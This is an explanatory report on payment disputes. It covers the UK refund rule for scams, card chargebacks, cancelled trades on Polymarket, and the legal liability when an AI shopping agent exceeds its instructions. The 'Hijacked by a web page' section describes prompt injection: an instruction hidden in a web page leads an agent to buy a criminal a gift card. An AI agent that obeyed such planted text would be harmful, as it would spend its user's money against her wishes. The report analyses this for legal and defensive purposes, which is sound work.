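The US card industry used this reasoning when it introduced chip cards. Since October 2015, a merchant without a chip-reading terminal has had to bear the loss, through a chargeback, when somebody pays with a counterfeit copy of a chip card (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The merchant can avoid this loss by buying a new terminal, while the cardholder can do very little about a copied card.

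### The UK's refund rule

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into authorizing a bank transfer. In the US, Regulation E would not require a refund. Since October 7, 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required refunds for APP scams over Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the first year of required refunds.

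The victim's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money must reimburse it for half. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It doesn't cover transfers abroad, transfers to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so it wouldn't help Joan if a real shop sent her the wrong coat. A bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for example by ignoring its warnings. It can't do either if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

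Banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund, so they paid for most of the refunds themselves.

The rule changed much more for some banks than for others. Most large banks had already signed a voluntary code, and the code's signatories refunded 68 percent of their customers' scam losses in 2023. Other firms refunded 17 percent, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee. But hardly any bank had paid for scam money that arrived in its own customers' accounts, and the rule required every bank to do so.

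The table shows what happened. The last two rows are estimates for scams outside the rule and compare 2023 with 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on transfers abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Losses on transfers to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

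Frontier Economics estimated that total losses fell by 21 percent, or about £73 million a year. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first twelve months and allowed for a regular summer peak. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, because later reports of the newest scams had not yet come in. The estimate therefore leaves out many investment scams, which victims can take a year or more to recognize.

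All the banks came under the rule at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. It looked instead at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money as a share of all the transfers they received cut that share by between 52 and 94 percent. The five with the lowest share cut it by at most 23 percent. One would expect this if liability drove the change, since the first group had the most to lose. But a firm that has had a few unusually bad months will often do better later anyway, so chance may account for some of the difference.

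Interviews with the firms give more direct evidence. One that had not signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holding back risky payments and monitoring incoming ones. It reported about half the losses it had forecast. The regulator had also started publishing large banks' scam records in October 2023, but few firms said this had made them spend more on prevention. The firms seem to have responded much more to the prospect of paying than to publicity.

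Losses were already falling before the rule began, down 18 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Banks had known the final terms since December 2023 and may have acted early, but a fall that started for other reasons would look the same in the data.

The trade body UK Finance reported more APP scam claims in 2025, but it counts a claim when the bank closes it, so its 2025 figures include many investment scams that took place before the rule. The increase therefore does not necessarily contradict Frontier's result.

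### Did customers take less care?

Banks refused about 3 percent of claims because the customer had not been careful enough. The share was still 3 percent after 18 months, when customers had made about 438,300 claims (PSR, 2026). Frontier found no evidence that customers had become less careful, and the regulator saw no significant moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment* (2026).

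This evidence is weaker than it seems. Banks told Frontier Economics that the test of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of customers had heard of the rule, and it can't have made the others less careful.

The rule also changed less for customers than for banks. The share of losses refunded rose by 11 percentage points, while a bank that received scam money went from paying almost nothing to paying half of each refund. The UK results are fairly good evidence that banks respond to liability, but poor evidence of how customers will behave once they know they are covered.

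The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small scams over goods and services. Customers might be less careful with small sums, but Frontier also saw some signs that fraudsters were asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

Some fraudsters apparently moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on transfers abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled in two years. Losses through crypto exchanges were already rising before the banks knew the final terms, so the rule explains less of that increase.

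Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in losses. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in scams abroad, and if scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain a year. Frontier still thinks a gain is more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

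### Visa's 106 million disputes

Card disputes are far more numerous than UK scam claims. Visa (2026) processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019. It gave the figure in a press release for six dispute tools, where it also blamed false disputes and inefficiency for billions of dollars in avoidable costs.

Card payments grew much faster than disputes. Visa's networks handled 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, according to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That was 86 percent more than the 138.3 billion that YCharts' *Visa Transactions Processed* lists for the year to September 2019. The dispute rate therefore fell from roughly 5.7 to 4.1 per 10,000 transactions, although the years for disputes and transactions don't match exactly.

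Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), in *Chargebacks*, found higher chargeback rates for purchases made without the physical card, such as online orders, than for in-person purchases. The overall rate can therefore change because people shop differently, so a fall in it doesn't prove that cardholders have become more honest.

A count of disputes also can't show how many complaints were true. It combines disputes over stolen cards, missing parcels and billing mistakes with false claims, and it leaves out complaints that merchants settle before the bank opens a dispute.

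Who wins a chargeback dispute doesn't reliably show who was in the right either. Hayashi and colleagues studied data from companies that processed more than 20 percent of US card payments made by signature, and found that merchants bore 70 to 80 percent of the chargebacks. Many of those merchants were probably in the wrong, but some may have given up because fighting would have cost more than the sale was worth.

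### How common are false claims?

Most estimates of first-party misuse come from merchants, who have to guess whether a buyer is lying. The most useful recent estimate is in Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, based on a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for merchants in 37 countries. On average, they believed that 17 percent of their fraud disputes were really first-party misuse. Visa sponsored the survey with Verifi, its dispute-services business, and the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association. Visa and Verifi both sell tools to combat this misuse.

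The survey shows no clear trend. The 17 percent was down from 20 percent in each of the two previous years, yet 64 percent of merchants said misuse was increasing. Both can be true if other fraud disputes increased faster. The survey also included more merchants from Europe and Latin America than before, which may have lowered the average.

In other surveys, merchants report only whether they have noticed an increase. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, surveyed more than 250 merchants for its *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026). According to eCommerceNews, 83.4 percent of large merchants in the survey had seen friendly fraud increase over three years. This figure can't be turned into a rate, because a merchant with two suspicious disputes instead of one would count as much as a merchant with thousands.

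About half of the chargebacks in the 2016 US data cited fraud. If 17 percent of those were first-party misuse, about one chargeback in twelve was a false fraud claim. This estimate is crude because it combines old American data with recent opinions from around the world. It also leaves out false claims that a parcel never came, which merchants in Visa's survey named as the most common abuse of refund policies.

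UK banks report far less abuse than merchants do. They rejected 0.2 percent of scam claims because they had proof that the customer invented the scam. A few banks said they suspected that invented claims were increasing but lacked the evidence to refuse them. Neither the banks' figure nor the merchants' measures how many people lie, because the banks count only cases they can prove and the merchants count cases they suspect.

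### Cancelling a bet after the result

Some firms hesitated to trade in May 2010 partly because officials might cancel their trades. Letting traders cancel their own trades creates a different problem.

Chen, Long and Su (2026), in *Ghost-Filled Orders*, studied this on Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade contracts that pay out if something happens, such as bitcoin's price rising in the next five minutes. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own computers, then settles each trade on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Between these two steps, a trader could make the settlement fail, for instance by moving the money out of the account, at an average cost of less than two cents.

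Suppose a trader agrees to pay $50 for contracts that will be worth $100 if bitcoin rises and nothing if it falls. If bitcoin rises, she lets the trade settle and makes $50. If it falls, she moves her money so the trade can't settle, and loses two cents. The person on the other side can lose $50 but can't make a profit.

Chen and colleagues collected 1.8 million failed settlements from August 2025 to May 2026. About 97 percent failed for a reason that a trader controlled, but many of these were probably innocent. On average, more than an hour passed between the trader's action and the failure, which suggests old orders and mistakes as well as tricks. The timing was often much closer when a settlement failed because the trader's money was gone. In those cases, 46 percent of the withdrawals they traced were in the same block of ledger entries as the failed settlement.

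They then looked at about 758,000 failures in which the trader had acted after a market closed or in the last minute before. Of these failures, 94 percent saved the trader from a loss. Traders avoided $61 million in losses and missed only $380,000 in gains.

Accidental failures alone are unlikely to be so one-sided, but part of the imbalance may have another cause. Once the result is known, other traders rush to accept old offers still open at prices that are now bad for their owners. The owners would have lost on most of these trades, whether the settlement failed by design or by accident. Comparing the failed orders with ones that settled would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

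The study also describes bursts of failures in the middle of trading. One five-minute bitcoin market on May 4, 2026, had seven bursts, and in six of them a single address caused more than 91 percent of the failures. Each burst removed many offers from the market at once, so the next trades happened at odd prices. One account repeatedly bought contracts at the lowest price during these bursts and sold them near the close.

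This looks like manipulation, but Chen and colleagues found no clear connection between the addresses that caused the failures and the accounts that profited. The profitable account may have belonged to the people behind those addresses, or its owner may just have noticed the pattern and left low bids in place.

They found 64,604 such bursts across Polymarket, and in 77 percent of them one address caused at least nine in ten of the failures. They also reported that, in 64 percent of the bursts for which they could compare prices before, during and after, the price during the burst was the highest or lowest of the three. This is weak evidence that the bursts moved prices, because the second of three random prices would be the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time.

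### Fees, deductibles and other deterrents

Chen and colleagues recommend locking the money as soon as the trade is matched, so that nobody can withdraw it before settlement. Polymarket now does something close to this for new users, whose withdrawals have to go through the company. Delaying settlement without a lock can make the problem worse. Another prediction market waited up to 10 seconds before settling, to help ordinary users compete with fast programs. Ordinary users couldn't cancel during the delay, but anyone who knew how to move money on the blockchain could watch the game for a few more seconds and then decide whether to cancel by withdrawing their money.

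A chargeback can't have such a lock, because buyers often need weeks to discover a problem. The main safeguard is the merchant's right to contest the claim. In Visa's survey, 83 percent of merchants use compelling evidence, such as earlier orders, against first-party misuse. According to Verifi's *First-party misuse continues to rise*, 79 percent of merchants say the card networks' newer evidence rules have blocked false disputes, but Verifi sells services that help merchants block disputes.

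Chargeback and arbitration fees do little to discourage a dishonest buyer, because merchants and banks usually pay them. Merchants in Visa's survey put the average cost of resolving a first-party misuse dispute at more than $80, so a merchant may sensibly let a false $50 claim succeed. Honest customers may also pay some of this cost, since 38 percent of merchants in the Chargebacks911 survey said chargeback costs influenced their prices.

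A deductible leaves part of the loss with the customer. Under the UK rule, a victim who loses £1,000 may get £900 back, and one who loses £90 may get nothing. Firms outside the old voluntary code made this deduction in 93 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent at firms that had signed it. The two groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the deduction makes customers more careful. A deductible also does little to prevent false claims, because someone who pretends that an accomplice cheated her out of £1,000 still gains £900.

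Refusing careless customers' claims should in theory affect behavior more directly, but UK banks apply this standard unevenly. One bank refused more than a quarter of claims for carelessness and others refused none, which makes it hard for customers to adjust to the standard.

Card networks also monitor merchants' disputes and set limits on them. In *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools*, the news aggregator AllMind AI puts Visa's threshold at 1.5 percent for merchants, with lower thresholds for acquirers. Monitoring gives a shop a reason to describe its goods accurately and answer complaints. But if false claims count toward the limit, a shop close to it also has a reason to refund people it believes are lying.

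Under the UK rule, the bank can require the customer to agree to a police report before it pays. This is a small burden for an honest victim and could deter someone from making a false claim.

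## Is a purchase that exceeds an AI agent's instructions unauthorized?

In the United States, the buyer's bank will usually treat a purchase that exceeds an AI agent's instructions as authorized. People who give an agent the means to pay will generally bear the cost of what it buys, even if it didn't follow their instructions. They have a better claim to a refund if a criminal hijacked the agent. Lawyers disagree about how firm these answers are, because the rules date from before such agents existed.

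### Permission given in advance

Payment law protects people well against theft but poorly against bad purchases. A bank can look for signs that a stranger is using a card, but it can't know that its customer wanted running shoes rather than hiking boots. The bank normally has to bear most or all of the loss from a payment its customer didn't authorize, but a customer who did authorize the payment usually has to take her complaint to the shop. The UK's refund rule for scams is unusual because it covers payments that the victim authorized.

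A user gives an AI agent permission in advance and is absent when the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, calls this authorization "prospective and conditional" in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The bank sees valid card details and a purchase, but it may never see the user's conditions.

Suppose Joan gives a shopping agent her card details and tells it to buy one pair of running shoes for at most $200. It could fail in four ways:

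- It buys hiking boots for $180.
- It buys the right shoes for $300.
- It buys the right shoes for $180, crashes, and orders them again.
- It reads an instruction that a criminal has hidden in a web page and buys the criminal a $200 gift card.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in a dispute with the bank. The last column is for a company whose agent makes similar mistakes when it orders bank transfers.

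| Failure | Debit card | Credit card | Business transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Joan | Joan | the company |
| Over budget | Joan | Joan | the company, unless the bank ignored a recorded limit |
| Ordered twice | Joan | Joan | the company, unless the bank skipped an agreed check |
| Hijacked | unclear | probably the bank | usually the company |

### What handing over a card does

For debit cards, Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. Actual authority is what the consumer really permitted. By that test alone, Joan could dispute the $300 purchase, because she had permitted only $200.

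But the definition in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under an official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" if the person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond the consumer's instructions. If Joan lends her brother her card for $200 shoes and he spends $300, the bank owes her nothing.

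This rule is hard to apply to software, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. One reading is that the agent is only Joan's tool, so she made the payment herself. Another is that she gave her card to the company that runs the agent. Under either reading, the payment doesn't count as unauthorized, so her claim fails.

Joan's best argument is that she never furnished an access device, which has to be something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. She might argue this if her bank issued a payment token that only the agent could use. If she were right, the exclusion would not apply, and the $200 limit would matter again. This argument is untested, and it doesn't help if she typed her card number into the agent's app.

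Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines authority more broadly. A purchase is authorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which depends on state law. *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by lawyers at the US firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives examples of the first two. An instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each gives express authority, a form of actual authority. An instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday also implies some discretion over how to do it.

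Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe from the cardholder's own conduct. A shop that receives an order with Joan's name, card and address can't see a limit she gave only to her agent. So even if the agent had no actual authority to spend $300, it may have had apparent authority. In any case, under an official comment on Regulation Z, a cardholder who gives someone her card is liable for charges that exceed that person's authority until she notifies the issuer.

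Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers wires and similar transfers sent by businesses, but not card purchases. Under New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order counts as the company's if the company authorized it or is bound by it "under the law of agency". The order also generally counts as the company's, "whether or not authorized", if the company and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. An AI agent that has the company's passcodes will pass most such procedures.

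### How settled is this?

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled". According to the alert, users who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows unless they had told the bank to stop accepting that party's payments or the bank broke its own security procedures.

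The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. It asks whether giving an agent access to an account amounts to providing an access device, and calls the position under Regulation Z "at best, unclear". Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may have to cover the cost of agents' mistakes. It notes that Regulation E's list of errors includes an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorized one. A bank that sends $300 when told to send $200 has clearly made an incorrect transfer, but this is less clear when the bank paid exactly what the agent told it to.

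Goodwin's reading fits the text best for an ordinary shopping mistake made with a card number the user supplied. The uncertainty is greater for special tokens and hijacked agents, and official guidance has not reduced it. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents' payments. Chargeflow still listed no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in an overview from late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

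### The wrong item

The hiking boots cost less than $200, so the agent kept to the one limit that is easy to check. Joan objects to the agent's judgment. An October 2026 article on Mondaq discusses a similar case in which an agent stays within budget but buys shoes that its user would never have chosen. The article leaves open whether the purchase was authorized, since that may depend on the payment method, the authority the user delegated and the facts.

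Joan's claim is also weaker if she keeps the boots, because neither regulation treats a payment as unauthorized if the customer benefited from it. Courts can read "benefit" broadly. In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his credit-card account. He could not claim unauthorized use, even though a third person may have made the charges.

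A customer who paid by credit card might instead use Regulation Z, which lets her dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this makes it easier for users of agents to back out of purchases at the merchant's expense, and warns merchants about buyers who merely dislike what the agent chose.

That room may be small. The official comments on this rule give the example of a buyer who refuses delivery because the goods don't comply with the contract. The boots comply with the order the shop received, so Joan would have to show that the agent's order did not bind her, which again depends on the agent's authority. Her best option is probably the shop's return policy.

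### Over budget

The $300 purchase broke a clear instruction, but that gives Joan little help in a claim against the bank. The comments about relatives and co-workers cover this case. If Joan tells the bank that the agent may no longer use her card, she will be protected against its later payments, but not against this one.

A limit is more useful if the bank or the shop knows about it. If the agent had sent the shop a record of Joan's $200 limit with the order, the shop could hardly claim that the agent had seemed free to spend $300. That would weaken any argument from apparent authority, but Joan would still have to overcome the comment that holds cardholders liable.

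Article 4A goes further for companies. A bank can use the article's second defense only if it also complied with the customer's recorded instructions restricting which orders it may accept. Suppose a company tells its bank in writing to reject any transfer above $10,000, and the bank has time to act on the instruction. If the company's agent later orders a $15,000 transfer and the bank accepts it, the bank loses that defense. If the company had given the limit only to its agent, the company would probably have to pay.

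A transmission error between a company and its bank can also bind the company. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-206*, an outside communication system that passes on a payment order counts as the sender's agent, and the terms it transmits count as the sender's. If the company asks for $1,000 and the system sends $10,000, the bank can treat the order as one for $10,000. It is unclear whether an AI agent's provider is such a system, because the agent may choose the payment as well as transmit it.

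### Ordered twice

The shop has two orders and may have shipped two pairs, so this is not the processing error of charging twice for one order. If the agent attached a new reference to the second order, as restored agents can, the shop's computers have no basis for treating it as a copy. Joan's position with the bank is then much the same as if the agent had bought the wrong item. She can argue somewhat more strongly that she never authorized a second pair, but she had still given the agent her card.

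Under Article 4A, New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* covers duplicate payments, payments to the wrong recipient and payments that are larger than intended, if the bank and its customer have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The customer has to prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error if it had followed it too.

For example, the company and the bank might agree that the bank will hold any second payment with the same invoice number. If the agent pays invoice 417 twice and the bank lets both payments through, the company can refuse to bear the cost of the second. If the agent gives the second payment a new number, the check would have missed it and the company bears the loss. The same provision could help with an over-budget payment, but it depends on what the sender intended, and a bank might argue that the agent sent exactly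 the amount it meant to.

### Hijacked by a web page

An agent's model reads web pages as text, and it can mistake an instruction on a page for a request from its user. A criminal can exploit this without learning Joan's card number.

Several CFPB answers favor Joan. In one example, a consumer gives a payment company her debit-card details to use a mobile wallet. A fraudster then hacks her phone and pays himself from the wallet. The CFPB treats this as an unauthorized transfer, even though she willingly gave the company her details. Carelessness also doesn't raise a customer's liability, so the bank couldn't refuse Joan's claim just because she had used an agent known to be easy to hijack.

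If a criminal tricks someone into giving away her account details, she has not "furnished" an access device either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) pointed out that the plain words of Regulation E support the opposite view, but that the regulation's official interpretation rejects it.

The bank would reply that Joan gave her card details to the agent willingly, without being tricked, and that the agent made the payment. If the agent is only her tool, deceiving it is like deceiving her, and Regulation E does not entitle a person to a refund when she is deceived into making a payment herself. The hacked wallet seems a closer comparison, because the criminal chose the purchase and Joan made no decision about it, but a court could reasonably disagree.

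Regulation Z is easier to apply here. Under its official comment, a purchase is unauthorized if a person obtained the card through fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The second part doesn't require the criminal to have had the card. A criminal who plants the instruction that causes a purchase arguably initiated it, and Joan received no benefit from the gift card. If the hidden text had instead sent the agent to an overpriced shop that delivered her shoes, her claim would be weaker because she would have received a benefit.

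A company that pays by bank transfer is usually worse off than Joan. A hijacked agent still has the right passcodes, so its orders pass the security procedure. The company may be able to show that the procedure was not commercially reasonable, which depends partly on the size, type and frequency of its usual orders. A procedure that let through the company's first transfer abroad, for 50 times its normal amount, would be easier to challenge than one that let through a routine payment.

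The Mondaq article distinguishes three cases, which can be hard to tell apart at first: an agent that misread its instructions, a real agent under a criminal's control, and a criminal's agent posing as a real one. The last is close to ordinary card theft. Under both regulations the bank has to prove that a payment was authorized, which should help a customer when the records are poor. But if Joan reports that her own agent made the purchase, she has already admitted the fact the bank most needs to prove.

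### Can Joan cancel the order as a mistake?

Instead of asking the bank for a refund, Joan could try to get out of her contract with the shop. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) is a model law that most states have adopted, though New York has not. Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors made in dealing with another party's automated system.

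Suppose Joan shops for herself and types 10 pairs of shoes instead of 1. She can't charge the purchase back, but under section 10 she can avoid the order if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Once she notices, she must promptly tell the shop that she made a mistake and did not mean to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the shoes, and must not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

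The right rarely matters in practice because a seller can avoid it by showing a confirmation screen. The drafters wanted to give sellers a reason to add one.

Suppose Joan asks for one pair and her agent orders ten. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual", and Joan made none. She could argue that because the Act treats an electronic agent as its user's tool and attributes its actions to her, including the order, the agent's error should also count as hers.

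That argument is logical, but it conflicts with the drafters' official comments. They limit the right to "human error" and classify an electronic agent's error as a "system error", which they leave mainly to the ordinary law of mistake. The comments are not part of the enacted text, so a court could depart from them. The drafters also foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent, but a broader definition would not turn the agent's error into one made by an individual.

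If Joan mistakenly tells her agent to buy ten pairs, the error is human, but she made it in dealing with her own agent, not the shop's, so Section 10 probably doesn't help her either.

Another part of section 10 is more promising because it covers machine errors. If two parties agree to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid an erroneous order that the other would have caught by following it too. Joan's agent and the shop might agree that the shop will compare each order with a limit she sets. If the shop skips the comparison and accepts an order for ten pairs, she could cancel. The rule would work better for a wrong quantity than for a poor choice of shoes, since it covers errors in what the parties send each other.

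Without such a procedure, Joan has to rely on the law of mistake. Her chances are best if the shop had reason to know of the error and she did not bear the risk of it. Two identical orders a minute apart might give the shop reason to suspect a mistake, but one order for hiking boots at the normal price would not. The drafters also wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, which suggests that Joan bears the risk.

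### A claim against the agent's provider

The company that provides the agent may owe Joan money for the $300 purchase even if the bank and the shop don't. Her claim against the bank is weak, mainly because she gave the agent her card, but she has a fairly strong claim against the provider, because what she told the agent to do matters more there.

Goodwin considers this the real area of legal risk, because the payment statutes don't settle it. Courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records survive. Many disputes will concern conditions the user never mentioned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the next plane. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable.

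At a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association discussed possible claims against an AI agent's provider. A user might sue for breach of contract, but the provider normally writes the contract. She might sue for negligence or a defective product if the agent was too easy to hijack. If the agent claimed to work for her while secretly favoring a shop, the provider might have broken laws against deceptive practices. People who act as agents for others also owe them duties of loyalty, but it is unclear whether a company owes the same duties when its software acts for a customer.

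Participants doubted that many people would bring small claims. Suing takes time and money, and most online providers use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. Joan's overspend was $100, so even a good claim may not be worth pursuing.

Joan may have a cheaper route if the agent's provider handles payments itself. According to the CFPB, a company that isn't a bank can still be a "financial institution" under Regulation E if it issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider with its own wallet could qualify and would then have to investigate errors that Joan reported.

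The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers made by a financial institution. But under an official comment, consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers by an institution's employee. Joan could argue that a provider's software should be treated like an employee. That would put the loss on the company that built the agent, but no authority cited here has accepted the argument.

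### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, whether a payment is authorised depends on the payer's consent. They have no direct equivalent of the US exclusion for furnished credentials, so a British customer has a better argument that she did not consent to a payment above her limit. The bank could answer that she consented when she set up the agent.

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, identifies three sets of rules that would interact in such a dispute. One covers consent, another requires customers to follow the card issuer's terms, and the third allocates the loss from unauthorised payments. A customer might therefore show that she never consented to a purchase and still lose some or all of her protection because she broke the issuer's terms by giving the agent her security details.

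The UK may also handle a hijacked agent differently. A scam victim whose payment counts as authorised can sometimes claim under the refund rule for bank transfers, but it is uncertain whether that rule applies when the criminal deceived only the customer's software.

The British government has acknowledged that the framework was not designed for autonomous AI. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments, stablecoins* (2026) reports that the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability still work for agents. The consultation closed on October 6, 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*, 2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a separate government plan for AI in finance lists uncertainty over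 liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption. The government wants industry to lead on new standards but is open to legislating.

HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* proposes requiring banks to let a regulated payment firm lodge a customer's mandate for a series of varying payments. The proposal isn't specific to agents, but it could help because the bank would know about any spending limit in the mandate before the agent paid, as it does when a US company records a limit under Article 4A.

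EU payment law has the same origin as the UK regulations and also decides whether a payment is authorized by whether the payer consented, so it leaves a similar doubt about permission given in advance. The EU's AI Act doesn't resolve that doubt. Chargeflow reports that shopping agents are not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, though the Act's duties to disclose the use of AI already apply. Even if a shop or provider met those duties, a European buyer in Joan's position would still not know who had to pay for the boots.

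## What have payment networks built for disputes over agents' purchases?

By November 2026, card networks and technology companies had developed several ways to record what a user allows an AI agent to buy. These records can show that an agent broke a clear limit, but they generally don't determine who has to pay. American Express has promised to protect customers from some agents' errors, though in October it still described this as a future protection.

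The systems differ mainly in when the user gives approval. She may approve each purchase after the agent fills the cart, or approve an instruction in advance and let the agent buy on its own.

### Approval at the checkout

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The wallet asks for approval of each payment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and agents can use it to pay without access to the user's card details.

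The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how an agent pays with the wallet. The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to buy something, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet keeps a record of what the user approved. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.

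This would have helped Joan with most of the failures in the previous section. She would have seen the hiking boots or the $300 total before paying, and a second order would have needed a second approval. But the record makes it harder for her to complain later. If she approves the boots without looking closely, the shop or the bank can point out that she accepted those boots at that price. She still keeps her card's existing protections, for example if the boots are defective.

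Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". She founded an AI company, so she may have a commercial interest in the problem. OpenAI expects users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period. Joan would then make her last decision before the agent had chosen anything.

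OpenAI had earlier tried agent payments with the payment company Stripe, developing the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard meant to help businesses sell through agents. Stripe released it with Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the US buy from Etsy sellers within the chat. OpenAI shelved that kind of checkout in 2026. A shared standard can make it easier for a shop to take an agent's order, but it doesn't by itself determine who pays if the order is wrong.

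### Approval in advance

American Express published its framework for recording instructions, Intent Intelligence, on October 13. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* divides the process into four stages:

1. The system captures Joan's instruction, including limits such as the shop and the maximum price. Joan proves her identity and approves it.
2. The system creates an identification number for the instruction and a token that carries its main limits.
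3. The agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential, which takes the place of Joan's card number. The instruction sets the scope of that credential.
4. At later points in the purchase, and in any dispute, the company can compare the order with what Joan approved.

According to etailment's *American Express* (2026), the limits a customer sets can include an expiry date, preferred merchants, or an instruction to buy when a product is back in stock. The customer can also make one purchase depend on another, for example by letting the agent buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

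A check before payment could prevent some bad purchases, much as price bands prevent some bad trades. If Joan's limit is $120, American Express could decline a $130 order. Inc. Russia reported a harder example from an American Express vice president, in which a customer asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent picks Adidas, and the company stops the payment.

To do that, American Express would have to know what is in the cart. A shop can share this information but doesn't have to, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported when American Express announced the service in April. Without those details, a $115 order for Nike shoes and a $115 order for Adidas shoes from the same shop would presumably look identical to American Express.

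None of this had been tested much by November. American Express confirmed in October that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet then became the first product to use American Express's wider set of tools for agents, but its users still approve each purchase.

Mastercard's program for agents, Agent Pay, gives an agent a token tied to an individual user. A related system, Verifiable Intent, keeps a single record of who authorized the agent, what that person told it to do, and what passed between the agent and the shop. Mastercard presents the record as an audit trail for disputes. The record of what passed between the agent and the shop could be useful if a buyer suspects that the shop's software got the buyer's agent to accept worse terms.

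Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, which are records of what the user asked for and approved. The signature is a code calculated from the record's text with a secret key. If somebody later changes "$120" to "$200" in the record, the code no longer matches, so neither the user nor the agent's provider can change the instruction undetected after a dispute has started.

Visa has a framework for agents' purchases called Intelligent Commerce. It has also introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa's head in India told a conference helps a shop verify an agent's identity and find out what the agent is allowed to do (Rai, 2026, *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*). This should help a shop tell a real agent from a criminal's imitation. It helps less when a real agent has misread its instructions or followed a criminal's instructions, because the agent's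 identity is still genuine.

| System | What it records or checks | When | Possible use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | items and total | just before payment | shows what the user accepted |
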